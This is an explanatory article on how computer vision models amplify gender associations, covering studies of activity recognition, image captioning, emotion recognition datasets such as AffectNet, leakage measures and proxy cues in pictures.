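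Tokas and colleagues measure how well gender predicts activity and how well activity predicts gender. For the first direction, they train one small model to guess the true activity from a person's gender, and another to guess the image classifier's predicted activity from the same information. If the second model performs better, the classifier has strengthened the link. The measure is the difference between the two performances divided by their sum, so it lies between −1 and 1. Before comparing the two, Tokas and colleagues add random errors to the true labels until they are as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions. Random errors weaken any link between gender and activity, so without this step an inaccurate classifier can seem to have reduced a stereotype when it has only made many mistakes.

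They tested nine image classifiers on part of imSitu and found much less exaggeration than the 2017 study did. In the direction from gender to activity, their measure ranged from −0.0015 to 0.0033, which is practically zero. On the original 2017 measure, eight of the nine classifiers scored between −0.001 and 0.003, compared with 0.050 for Zhao and colleagues' model. On Wang and Russakovsky's measure, all nine weakened the links in both directions.

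These results suggest that models don't always amplify the skew in the pictures they learn from, but they don't overturn the earlier findings. Tokas and colleagues excluded verbs for which one gender outnumbered the other by three to one or more, including those for which the 2017 study found the most amplification. They also report only totals, in which opposite changes can cancel out.

The choice of measure also depends on what an unbiased dataset would look like. Tokas and colleagues imagine a company that hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants. These data are unbiased by Wang and Russakovsky's measure because the hiring rates are equal, but not by the predictability measure, because its standard is equal numbers in every combination of gender and hiring outcome. Tokas and colleagues recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure for cases like hiring, and their own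 predictability measure where equal numbers are a sensible goal, such as in pictures of men and women indoors and outdoors.

### Captions and names

A captioning model writes a sentence about a picture, so it can choose "person" instead of "man" or "woman". In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a standard captioning model of the time on MS-COCO pictures showing about three men for every woman. Even with that option, the model used a male word for 34% of the women and a female word for 4% of the men. It avoided gendered words about equally often for both, in roughly a fifth of the captions.

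Much of this gap could come from men outnumbering women overall, which makes "man" a good guess in any setting. But the errors also varied with the objects in the picture. The model gave the wrong gender in 7% of the pictures with snowboards and 30% of those with umbrellas. Men made up 40% of the people mentioned with motorcycles in captions written by people, and 81% in the model's captions. Women's share of the people mentioned with umbrellas rose from 40% to 64%. Some of the increase for men may come from the model writing "man" where people had written "person" or "rider", since the totals include neutral words.

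Burns and colleagues also tested which part of the picture the model relied on most for the gendered word. They blanked out one small patch at a time and recorded which patch most lowered the probability of the correct word, "man" or "woman". That patch lay on the person in only 43% of cases, compared with 21% for a patch chosen at random.

Human captions aren't a neutral standard either. Burns and colleagues noticed that people sometimes called a snowboarder a "man" when the clothing hid any sign of gender. If a model has learned the same habit, comparing its output with these captions can't reveal it. The same problem applies to annotators' emotion labels.

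Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, apply the two directions to image captions. If a model wrongly writes that a woman is holding a knife, it may have inferred the woman from the knife or the knife from the woman. In the first case they recommend training on more pictures of men with knives, and in the second on more pictures of women with other objects. To measure the links, they remove either the gendered words or the object words from captions and train a classifier to guess the missing words. They then compare how well it guesses on the model's captions and on human ones, which gives a score from −1 to 1.

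Nair and colleagues tested ten models trained on MS-COCO captions, and eight of them strengthened the link from object to gender. The largest increase was 0.27, for an early captioning model, while a more recent one called BLIP scored 0.10. Three other models, including LLaVA, were trained on different data. Their captions had slightly weaker links from object to gender than the human captions did, but Nair and colleagues note that this compares two sets of captions and does not measure amplification.

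All 13 models had weaker links from gender to object than people did. Part of that result may be an artefact of the formula, which multiplies the classifier's success by how often the object words occur, so a model that mentions fewer objects than people do will score lower. Even so, the captioning results, like the keyboard example, suggest that the problem is mainly in how models infer gender from the surroundings.

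Accurate captions can also describe men and women differently. In *Run Like a Girl!*, Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023) studied the names people give to someone playing a sport, using pictures that had each been named by about 30 people. They compared names that mention the sport, such as "surfer" or "tennis player", with general words such as "woman" or "boy". On average, 46% of the names for men and boys mentioned the sport, compared with 35% for women and girls. Only 30% of the people playing sport in these pictures were women or girls, although women make up about 44% of American college athletes and 45% of adults who take part in sport in England.

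Harrison and colleagues then examined a model that had learned to reproduce the whole range of names people gave each picture. It gave sports names 48.5% of the weight for men and 36.6% for women, nearly the same gap as in the human data, and they found no evidence of amplification. This would be expected if amplification comes from forcing a model to choose one name, because this model could divide its weight among several. A model limited to one name could easily widen the gap. For one picture of a female surfer, 16 people answered "woman" and 14 "surfer", while for a male surfer 24 answered "surfer" and 6 "man". A model that returned only the most common name would call her a woman and him a surfer. But the test included only 89 pictures, so it could have missed a modest amount of amplification.

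## What does skewed training data do to emotion recognition?

The best-documented stereotypes in facial expression recognition link men with anger and women with happiness. People make the same associations, and people label the training pictures, so a skew in a dataset can come from the labellers as well as from the faces.

### Angry men and happy women

Becker, Kenrick and colleagues (2007), in *The Confounded Nature of Angry Men and Happy Women*, ran seven studies of this tendency in people. In the simplest, they asked 126 students to imagine either an angry or a happy face and then say what sex it was. Of the students who imagined an angry face, 75% had pictured a man, compared with 39% of those who imagined a happy face. In another study, 38 students labelled photographs of men and women as angry or happy by pressing a key as quickly as they could. In tasks like this, participants were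 faster and more accurate at recognising anger on men's faces and happiness on women's. According to *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*, nearly all of Becker and colleagues' procedures showed the same link, including ratings of computer-generated faces. An androgynous face also looks more male to people when it is angry and more female when it is happy, according to *The adaptive value associated with expressing and perceiving angry-male and happy-female faces*.

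Becker and colleagues discuss several possible causes. Some of the research they cite suggests that women smile more and men show anger more often, so people could learn the link from experience. They could also learn it from cultural stereotypes, even if there were no real difference. Finally, the link may come from the anatomy of faces. Experiments with neutral faces led Becker and colleagues to suggest that masculine features partly resemble an angry expression, and feminine features a happy one. For example, a heavy brow might be mistaken for a lowered one.

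These causes would affect a training set differently. If men look angry more often in photographs, the skewed labels are correct. If annotators rely on a stereotype, some of the labels are wrong. And if men's faces look angrier at rest, annotators and models could both mistake men's neutral expressions for anger without having learned any stereotype.

### How skewed the datasets are

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues counted the women and men under each label in AffectNet's training set. The last column below, derived from their counts, gives each label's share of the chi-squared statistic used to calculate Cramér's V.

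| Label | Women | Men | Women's share | Share of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 6,962 | 17,803 | 28.1% | 46.3% |
| Happy | 79,797 | 54,241 | 59.5% | 40.4% |
| Neutral | 33,708 | 40,858 | 45.2% | 7.9% |
| Sad | 11,175 | 14,156 | 44.1% | 3.9% |
| Surprise | 6,439 | 7,588 | 45.9% | 1.1% |
| Disgust | 1,733 | 2,054 | 45.8% | 0.3% |
| Fear | 3,117 | 3,222 | 49.2% | under 0.1% |
| All | 142,931 | 139,922 | 50.5% | 100% |

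With two genders, a label's contribution to chi-squared simplifies to

$$\frac{n_y\,(s_y - s)^2}{s\,(1-s)}$$

where $n_y$ is the number of faces with the label, $s_y$ is women's share of them and $s$ is women's share of the whole dataset. "Angry" contributes about 4,980 and "happy" about 4,340, out of a total of 10,747. Dividing the total by the 282,853 faces gives 0.038, and the square root of that is the V of 0.19. Only 9% of the faces are angry, but "angry" contributes the most because women's share of it is so far from half. "Happy" has a smaller skew but covers 47% of the faces.

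Women are mildly underrepresented under the other five labels, mostly because so many of them are under "happy" that fewer are left for the rest. Women make up 45% of the faces that are neither happy nor angry, and their share under each of the five labels is within four points of that figure.

FER+, a relabelled version of an older collection of small greyscale pictures from the web, has a similar pattern. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2022) reports that FairFace classified 50.1% of the faces in FER+ as women's, compared with 36% of the angry faces and 61% of the happy ones.

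Both datasets would therefore pass a check of overall balance. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) distinguishes representational bias, where a group is over- or under-represented in a dataset as a whole, from stereotypical bias, where it is over- or under-represented within particular labels. A check of overall balance detects only the first. AffectNet has almost no representational bias by gender, but a good deal of stereotypical bias.

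### Annotators or photographs?

Counting labels can't show whether the men in AffectNet looked angrier or the annotators only thought so. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) tried to separate the two by measuring facial movements. They used the Facial Action Coding System, which describes an expression as a set of muscle movements called action units (AUs). In this system, happiness combines raised cheeks with lip corners pulled up, and anger combines a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, and tightened eyelids and lips.

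For Chen and Joo, labels are unbiased if women and men whose faces make the same movements receive the label equally often:

$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AU}, \text{woman}) = P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AU}, \text{man})$$

This resembles equalised odds, but it tests the annotators instead of a model and uses the movements detected by a program called OpenFace in place of the true label.

In AffectNet, annotators labelled 86.0% of women and 77.8% of men happy when their cheeks and lip corners were both raised. When only the lip corners were raised, the figures were 72.5% and 60.8%. In ExpW and RAF-DB, two other collections of web pictures, annotators also labelled smiling women happy more often than smiling men. The relative differences were larger for anger. Among AffectNet faces with a lowered brow, annotators labelled 28.7% of the men and 11.2% of the women angry. In RAF-DB, the figures were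 29.5% for men and 6.1% for women.

By a rough estimate from these figures, annotators account for around 40% of the gap in "happy" labels between women and men among AffectNet faces without raised cheeks, and slightly under half of the gap among faces with raised cheeks. The rest comes from the pictures. Among faces without raised cheeks, 29.2% of the women and 16.5% of the men are labelled happy, a gap of 12.7 points. The labelling rates imply that about 28% of these women and 15% of these men had raised lip corners, so the women smile more in the pictures. If they had smiled only as often as the men, annotators would still have labelled about 21.6% of them happy, leaving a gap of about 5 points.

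For anger, annotators may account for more of the skew. In AffectNet's training set overall, men are 2.6 times as likely as women to be labelled angry. The ratio is also 2.6 among faces with a lowered brow and 2.3 among faces without one, so the skew can't be due mainly to men lowering their brows more often. But Chen and Joo could control for only one facial movement at a time, because many combinations of the four movements were too rare. Men with lowered brows may therefore also have tightened their lips more often than women with lowered brows did.

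The method also depends on OpenFace being fair. Chen and Joo checked it against 24,600 pictures coded by experts, and its accuracy for the two facial movements associated with happiness was nearly the same for men and women. But accuracy can be equal even when the errors for men and women run in opposite directions, as in case A of the 400 faces. If OpenFace tended to detect smiles that weren't there in men and to miss real ones in women, annotators who got both right would seem biased. For the lowered brow, OpenFace's accuracy was 85% for men and 93% for women until Chen and Joo set a separate threshold for each gender. They had no expert codes to check how well it detected tightened eyelids and lips.

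Chen and Joo found no significant difference between the labels given to men and women in two laboratory collections. They suggest that experts often vet laboratory pictures, whereas people without special training often label pictures from the web. But the two collections contain only 980 and 1,207 photographs. In one of them, among photographs where only the lip corners were raised, the share labelled happy was 10 percentage points higher for women. That gap was nearly the same as in AffectNet, but the sample was too small for it to be significant. The laboratory results are therefore weak evidence that careful labelling removes the bias.

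Chen and Joo also tested whether a model learns the annotators' labelling habits. They trained a network on ExpW to recognise happiness and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. They then changed some of ExpW's labels at random so that women and men with the same facial movements were equally likely to be labelled happy, and trained again. The gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5. However, they also balanced the second training set by gender and movement, so the new labels may not explain the whole reduction.

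AffectNet also includes about 540,000 pictures labelled by a network that was trained on the human-labelled ones. Among faces with a lowered brow, the network labelled 37.4% of men and 11.8% of women angry. This gap of 25.6 points is wider than the 17.5-point gap in the human labels. The two sets contain different pictures, so the comparison doesn't prove that the network amplified the link between men and anger, but the network clearly didn't correct it. Models trained on the automatic labels inherit this skew.

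### Two experiments with controlled skews

Real datasets differ in too many ways to show what a skew does by itself, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues created skews deliberately, with FER+ in 2022 and AffectNet in 2024.

In the 2022 experiment, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues started with a version of FER+ in which every label had equal numbers of women and men. They then changed the gender mix of one label, either "angry" or "happy", in steps from all men to all women, while keeping the labels' relative sizes the same. For each mix, they trained a fairly simple network, VGG11, from scratch ten times. The table below gives average recall on the test set for the two extreme mixes and for a balanced dataset of the same size, about 9,475 images.

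| Label and training mix | Men's recall | Women's recall | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, men only | 81.3% | 51.9% | −29.4 points |
| Angry, balanced | 76.3% | 73.2% | −3.1 points |
| Angry, women only | 55.9% | 76.0% | +20.2 points |
| Happy, men only | 89.1% | 78.0% | −11.1 points |
| Happy, balanced | 87.7% | 87.8% | +0.1 points |
| Happy, women only | 72.9% | 87.9% | +15.0 points |

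Most of each gap came from worse recognition of the missing group. When the training set had no angry women, for instance, women's recall for "angry" fell by 21 points while men's rose by 5. Recall changed less for the labels that kept an even mix of women and men, though removing men from "happy" lowered women's recall for "angry" from 73% to 68%. Recall for "disgust" was always 8 to 24 points lower for women, even though that label stayed balanced, but this result is unreliable because the dataset has so few disgusted faces.

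Mild skews made no noticeable difference. The gap for "angry" stayed close to its level with balanced training data when women were roughly 44% to 56% of the angry faces, and the gap for "happy" did the same when they were 37.5% to 62.5% of the happy faces. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues called these ranges a safe zone. In FER+, women are 61% of the faces labeled "happy", which is just inside the zone, but 36% of those labeled "angry", which is well outside it.

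The 2024 experiment was larger and also tested what happens when a group is missing from the whole dataset. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues again balanced every label, this time in AffectNet, and drew 88 training sets of about 117,375 images each. In 11 sets, women's share was the same for every label and ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. In the other 77, they varied women's share of one of the seven labels at a time over the same range and kept the other six evenly split between women and men. They trained a ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on general photographs, three times on each set and averaged the results.

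Removing one gender entirely from the training set had surprisingly little effect. Average recall was 0.06 lower for women than for men when the set had no women, and 0.07 higher when it had no men. The only large gap was for "angry", where recall was 0.24 lower for women than for men after training on men alone. Training on women alone did little harm to recognition of angry men.

Skewing one label had a much greater effect. With no women among the angry training faces, women's recall for "angry" was 44 points below men's, and with no men among them it was 47 points above. For "neutral", the corresponding gaps were 69 and 76 points. As in 2022, the missing group lost far more recall than the other group gained. The effect was mostly limited to the skewed label, but when that label was "happy" or "neutral", the two largest, gaps of up to about 20 points also appeared in other labels, generally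 in the opposite direction.

### Why a skewed label does more damage than a missing group

The two extreme training sets without angry women each contained 6,962 angry men. One had no women at all, and the model trained on it had a 24-point gap between men and women for "angry". The other had equal numbers of women and men under every other label, and the model trained on it had a 44-point gap. Adding tens of thousands of women under other labels therefore made the model worse at recognising anger in women, relative to men.

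Dominguez-Catena and colleagues attribute this to how useful gender is for predicting the label. If women are rare under every label, gender doesn't help distinguish "angry" from "sad", so the model has to rely on the expression. But the model can improve its accuracy on the training data by never labelling a woman "angry" if women are missing only from that label.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this incentive is. Let $x$ be the expression and $g$ the apparent gender, and suppose for simplicity that the two are independent among faces with the same label. The odds that a face is angry are then

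$$\frac{P(\text{angry}\mid x,g)}{P(\text{other}\mid x,g)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{angry})\,P(\text{angry})}{P(x\mid \text{other})\,P(\text{other})} \times \frac{P(g\mid \text{angry})}{P(g\mid \text{other})}$$

Gender matters only through the last fraction. If women are 10% of the faces with each label, the fraction is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and gender makes no difference. In the real AffectNet, women are 28.1% of the angry faces and 52.7% of the others, so the fraction is 0.53 for women and 1.52 for men. A model that followed the training data exactly would need nearly three times as much evidence from the expression to label a woman angry as to label a man angry. If women appeared only among the other faces, their fraction would be zero, and the model would never label a woman angry, whatever her expression. If the data contained no women at all, their fraction would be 0/0, which is undefined, and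 the model could only apply what it had learned from men.

This also explains why other labels showed gaps in the opposite direction. If a model is less likely to label women as angry, it will more often correctly identify women who are sad or afraid.

The explanation doesn't account for the 24-point gap after training on men alone, or for the lack of a similar gap after training on women alone. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suggest that men and women may express emotions differently, but they didn't test this. Becker and colleagues' idea about anatomy would also fit these results. If men's faces look somewhat angry to begin with, a model that has learned anger from women should recognize it easily in men. It should also label men who aren't angry as angry, but recall doesn't measure those errors.

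In all of these experiments, balancing the number of women and men under each label leaves any bias in the annotators' judgements in place. If annotators need a stronger expression before they call a woman angry, the women labelled angry in a balanced dataset will still have stronger expressions than the men labelled angry. The test labels come from the same annotators, so recall measures the model's agreement with them.

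### Is a mild skew harmless?

Unlike the 2022 experiment, the 2024 experiment found no safe zone. Even small skews seemed to affect the models, and for most labels the gap grew roughly in proportion to the skew. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suspect this is because the 2024 training sets were about twelve times as large. That is plausible, because a model needs many examples to learn a weak pattern. But they also changed the network, its earlier training and the image quality, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

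The results for anger may not conflict, because the mildest skews tested in 2024 had 40% or 60% women, both outside the 2022 safe zone of 44% to 56%. The results conflict only for "happy", whose safe zone included those mixes.

The safe zone may also be only the range where the effect was too small to detect. In 2022, going from no angry women to no angry men moved the gap by 49.5 points. If the change were steady, going from 50% women to 44% would move it by less than 3 points. The gap on the balanced data had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a change that small could easily go undetected even when averaging ten runs. The safest reading is that a mild skew does little damage, though it may still do some.

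### Real datasets and newer models

*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) tested the kind of real data developers train on, rather than extreme mixes. It combined AffectNet, RAF-DB, ExpW and Fer2013 (the collection behind FER+) into one training set of 404,755 faces, then used it to train or fine-tune seven models, including CLIP and two designed specifically for expressions.

In the combined data, angry women made up 1.4% of all faces and angry men 6.6%, so women were only about 17% of the angry faces. Happy women made up 20.0% of all faces and happy men 21.8%, which Hosseini and colleagues describe as no significant disparity. As with the ovens in MS-COCO, these similar percentages are misleading, because women were only 37.8% of the people in the data but nearly half of the happy faces. About 53% of the women were labelled happy, compared with 35% of the men. Cramér's V,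 calculated from these percentages, is about 0.20, nearly the same as for AffectNet alone.

The figure of 37.8% is suspicious because AffectNet supplies most of the combined pictures, and FairFace classified half of AffectNet's faces as women's. Hosseini and colleagues used a different classifier, DeepFace, which must have classified many of the same faces differently. They argue that using one classifier throughout keeps comparisons between models valid, though they accept that its errors may be systematic. If DeepFace mistook many women for men, the true gender gaps are probably larger than the measured ones.

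All seven models had gender gaps. Recall for "angry" differed between women and men by 4.6 points for the smallest network, MobileNet, and by 15.4 points for CLIP. For "happy", the differences ranged from 6.8 to 11.9 points. The results include the size of each gap but not which gender it favours. These gaps are smaller than the controlled experiments would suggest. Linear interpolation between the 2024 extremes would predict a gap of 18 or 19 points for "angry" when women are 28% of the angry faces.

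Higher accuracy didn't bring smaller gaps. POSTER, one of the specialised models, had the highest average recall, 62.4%, but a gap of 11.6 points for "angry". ResNet, an older design, averaged 54.7% and had a gap of 9.0 points. Hosseini and colleagues combined four fairness measures over gender, age and race into one score, on which ResNet did best and ViT, a newer type of network called a transformer, did worst. This ranking is less certain than the gaps themselves, because the score uses only the worst expression for each measure and the models didn't all receive the same training. Four had full training for 30 passes through the data, while CLIP and the two specialised models had 5 passes of fine-tuning.

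Accuracy can also differ by gender when the labels are not skewed. Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, trained six networks on laboratory videos of 50 people, each of whom showed the same six emotions, so neither gender could be overrepresented in one emotion relative to the others. Some of the networks still recognised emotions more accurately in one gender than in the other. With only 50 people, though, a few unusually expressive faces could produce such a difference.

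## Why do associations appear without demographic labels?

The networks in the controlled experiments on AffectNet learned only from faces and emotion labels, with no gender labels. A shortage of angry women among those faces still lowered the networks' recall for "angry" on women's faces. If a developer deletes the gender column from a dataset, a model can still learn the link from the pictures. Leaving gender out of a text prompt is no safer, since an image generator asked for "a person" still has to give that person some appearance.

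Meister and colleagues use the term "fairness through blindness" for the idea that a model can't be biased about gender if it has no information about gender. Removing all of that information from photographs is very hard.

### How gender gets in

A model can learn these associations most directly from people's appearance. Faces, hair and clothes are in the pixels, so a model learning to recognise cooking can use them. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao and colleagues found a sign that models do. Amplification from gender to object in MS-COCO grew with the size of the person in the picture (a correlation of 0.89), as you would expect if gender affects the model's answer only when the person is clearly visible. But the effect was small on average, and pictures with large figures also differ from other pictures in many ways.

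Gender also comes in through proxy cues, such as a grassy background or a running pose, that are more common in pictures of one gender. Pictures of an activity may also often include people or objects that the dataset doesn't label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, give the example of children, who might appear often in pictures of cooking and who appear with women more often than with men across all pictures. If the dataset has no label for children, balancing the numbers of men and women who cook won't remove this pattern.

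Suppose a dataset has 200 women and 200 men, and exactly half of each are cooking:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, with a child | 60 | 40 |
| Cooking, no child | 40 | 60 |
| Another activity, with a child | 30 | 10 |
| Another activity, no child | 70 | 90 |

A model that could detect only the child would be right most often if it answered "cooking" for every picture with a child (correct for 100 of 140) and gave another answer for the rest (correct for 160 of 260). It would then label 90 women and 50 men as cooking. Women would be 64% of the predicted cooks, although they are 50% of the real ones and the model has no information about gender. A real model detects much more than the child, so the skew would probably be smaller, but it would arise in the same way.

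Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, explain formally why balancing doesn't help here. It means choosing pictures so that a feature $a$ is equally common in every group $g$:

$$P(a \mid g) = P(a)$$

A developer can balance a dataset for "cooking" because every picture is labeled with a verb. To balance it for children, the developer has to know which pictures contain them. MS-COCO has labels for only 80 types of object, and everything else in its pictures stays unbalanced.

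Even when features are labelled, a model can amplify the link between a group and a combination of them. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of handwritten digits, which they divided arbitrarily into two groups. They turned some corner pixels white so that each corner was white equally often in both groups. But when both left-hand corners were white, the picture belonged to one particular group 80% of the time. In the trained model's predictions, that share was 92%. Measuring one corner at a time showed no amplification. Real pictures contain many such combinations. In MS-COCO, 78.8% of images have more than one labelled object, and there are far too many combinations to balance them all.

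### Leakage

To find out how much information about gender gets through, Wang and colleagues train a second, small network, which they call an attacker. The attacker never sees the picture. It receives only the labels, and has to guess whether the person is a man or a woman. Its success rate is the *dataset leakage*. With $N$ pictures, $Y_i$ for the labels of picture $i$, $g_i$ for the person's gender and $f$ for the attacker,

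$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(Y_i) = g_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues give the attacker equal numbers of men and women, so guessing blindly would score 50%. If 67 of 100 women are cooking and the rest coaching, while 33 of 100 men are cooking and the rest coaching, an attacker that guesses "woman" for cooking and "man" for coaching is right 67% of the time. If both verbs have an even split, it can't do better than 50%.

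*Model leakage* is the success rate of another attacker, $f'$, trained on the model's predictions $\hat{Y}_i$ instead of the true labels. Before comparing the two, Wang and colleagues match their accuracy by adding random errors to the true labels, as Tokas and colleagues later did for their own measure. Writing $a$ for the model's accuracy and $r(Y_i, a)$ for the labels with errors, Wang and colleagues compare

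$$\lambda_D(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(r(Y_i, a)) = g_i\right], \qquad \lambda_M(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f'(\hat{Y}_i) = g_i\right]$$

and define amplification as the difference:

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the predictions reveal more about gender than they would if all the model's mistakes were random. Accuracy is measured with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of the model's positive answers that are correct.

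### Balancing the verbs

Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to recognise activities in imSitu and another to recognise objects in MS-COCO. Neither was trained to predict gender. They then repeated the training on smaller versions of both datasets, with equal numbers of women and men for each label in imSitu and very nearly equal numbers in MS-COCO, where one picture has many labels. The percentages below show how often the attacker predicted gender correctly, and amplification is in percentage points.

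| Training data | From true labels | From labels with matched errors | From predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |
| MS-COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| MS-COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |

In the balanced imSitu, an attacker can learn almost nothing about gender from the true verb, but can still guess gender from the model's predictions three times out of four. Balancing lowered leakage from the labels by 14 points, but leakage from the predictions by only 2. In MS-COCO, it lowered leakage from the predictions by a more useful 7 points, but amplification didn't fall in either dataset.

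The experiment also tests the effect of no longer having a model predict gender. In imSitu, an attacker could guess gender correctly 78.4% of the time from a model that predicted both activity and gender, and 76.9% of the time from one that predicted only activity. Without gender prediction, amplification fell from 21.9 to 20.5 points in imSitu and from 12.9 to 9.9 in MS-COCO.

The amplification figures depend heavily on adding errors to the true labels to match the model's accuracy. In the original imSitu, predictions leak only 8.7 points more than the unaltered labels. The gap grows to 20.5 points after matching because the model is so inaccurate (an F1 score of 40) that the added errors hide most of the gender information in the labels. In the balanced data, matching makes hardly any difference because the labels contain little gender information. Predictions leaked about as much after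 balancing as before, and this result seems more solid because it doesn't depend on matching.

The two attackers also receive different inputs. The one that uses true labels gets a verb, while the one that uses predictions gets the model's raw score for every verb, about 200 numbers per picture. These scores can reveal gender even when the model's top answer doesn't. A woman and a man who are both coaching might both get the label "coaching", but the woman's picture might score slightly higher for "teaching". Some of the leakage may therefore never reach a user who sees only the top answer, though it would reach a developer who reused the scores in another system.

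Tokas and colleagues obtained a very different result with the same idea. Leakage amplification was practically zero for all nine models they trained on their own balanced version of imSitu. They scored the attackers by how confident their correct guesses were, so their values don't convert into percentage points, but a value near zero should still mean that the predictions revealed hardly more than the labels. The results may conflict because an attacker can learn less from final answers than from a full set of scores. Tokas and colleagues also criticise the measure for being sensitive to the design of the attacker. Wang and colleagues had tried seven combinations of attacker design and training data on MS-COCO and got fairly stable results, between 68.5% and 71.0%. They regard any such figure as a lower bound, since a better attacker might find more.

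Leakage also doesn't show whether the model inferred the activity from gender or made different mistakes for women and men for some other reason. Nor does it show which activities the model links to which gender. A model that tended to see women as coaches and men as cooks would leak gender just as much as one that did the reverse. The balanced-data result shows that a model's outputs can differ by gender when its labels don't, but showing that the differences follow a stereotype requires counts for individual labels.

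Hirota and colleagues found leakage in newer networks too. On MS-COCO, they measured leakage scores of 13.4 for ResNet-50 and, for two more recent designs, 14.3 for Swin-T and 18.2 for ConvNeXt-B. A score of 0 would mean that the predictions revealed no more than the true labels. Balancing the groups by repeating pictures from the smaller one reduced the scores to 9.7, 10.5 and 13.7. This is more encouraging than the 2018 result, but most of the leakage remained. The scores aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because Hirota and colleagues weight each correct guess by the attacker's confidence.

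### Finding the proxy cues

If balancing labels leaves so much gender information behind, that information must be in the pictures. Meister and colleagues looked for it by hiding parts of each picture and training a classifier to guess gender from the rest. They labeled gender from each picture's five MS-COCO captions, at least two of which had to use a word such as "man" or "woman".

They report results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. If one picture of a woman and one of a man are drawn at random, AUC is the percentage of the time that the classifier scores the woman's picture as more likely to show a woman, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't reward a classifier for always answering "man" in a dataset where 69% of the people are men.

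| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full picture | 93.4 |
| Person only, on a black background | 92.7 |
| Background, with the person's outline blanked out | 79.6 |
| List of the labelled objects in the picture | 75.4 |
| Silhouette of the person, no background | 74.8 |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8 |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| Pose alone, with size and position made equal | 58.0 |
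| Size and position of the rectangle around the person | 58.0 |
| Average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 58.0 |

Most of the information about gender in an image is in the person's appearance, but there is some almost everywhere else. Developers have tried covering people as one remedy, but gender can still be predicted with an AUC of 70.8. Much of this probably comes from objects, since a list of the objects alone gives an AUC of 75.4. Skateboards, ties and snowboards are most strongly associated with men, and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears with women. Even ten of the 80 object types, chosen at random, give an AUC of 58.

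The colour result is the strangest, since three numbers per picture are enough to rank 58 pairs out of 100 correctly. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. Pose also ranks 58 pairs out of 100 correctly, and this cue is closer to a stereotype. The poses the classifier took for men's more often showed action, such as jumping or playing a sport, while those it took for women's more often showed someone standing still. Women also filled more of the picture, 18% on average compared with 13% for men.

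An AUC of 58 is still a weak signal. It means getting 42 out of 100 pairs wrong, which is too many to reliably tell a person's gender. But a model can combine many weak signals, so removing any one of them achieves little.

Some of these cues may also come from the caption writers. Burns and colleagues noticed that they sometimes called a snowboarder a "man" when clothing hid the person's gender. Such guesses would inflate the results for backgrounds and objects, but they can't easily explain the results for close-ups, where the person is clearly visible.

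The cues are partly specific to MS-COCO. When Meister and colleagues trained the classifier on MS-COCO images with the people covered and tested it on Open Images, AUC fell from about 71 to 61. The classifier kept roughly half of its advantage over chance on a dataset that different people had collected using a different method.

### Does a model use what it could learn?

Meister and colleagues show only that a cue is present and that a classifier trained to look for gender can learn it. A model trained to recognise cooking has a different goal and might ignore a cue such as the picture's average colour. They make no causal claims about any cue, nor do they claim that any particular one leads to harm. Some cues may reflect differences that people would want to keep.

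To show that a model uses a cue, a researcher has to change only that cue and see whether the output changes. In the cooking example, the researcher could edit the child out of photographs of people at a stove and compare the model's scores for "cooking" before and after. If the scores fall, the model was using the child as a cue.

Tokas and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with an invented cue. They trained a network to say whether a picture from MS-COCO contained a sink, using 288 pictures for each combination of gender and answer. For training, they added a pixel with a fixed value to some of the pictures, more often to men's than women's when there was a sink, and more often to women's than men's when there wasn't. The labels stayed balanced. The network was right about 55% of the time on test pictures without the pixel and 71% to 75% of the time on pictures with it, so it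 had learned to use the cue. The link from gender to the network's answers also strengthened as the pixel's distribution became more uneven. Such a pixel is much easier to learn than a child or a hairnet, so the experiment shows that a network can learn a gender association through a cue even when the labels are balanced, but not how much this happens with ordinary photographs.

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) explain in *Gender Slopes* that comparing real photographs of men and women isn't enough to isolate the effect of gender, because the photographs also differ in hairstyle, background and many other ways that could change the output. They therefore used a neural network to edit faces, making each one more masculine or more feminine in seven steps. They kept the edits within the skin of the face, so that hair and background stayed the same. They also held apparent age and smiling constant,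 since the network might otherwise have changed those along with gender.

The original pictures came from web searches for 129 job titles. Joo and Kärkkäinen sent the edited versions to four commercial image-labelling services, from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they calculated the share of pictures $y_k$ that received it at step $k$, and divided by the share at the neutral middle step $c$:

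$$z_k = \frac{y_k}{y_c}$$

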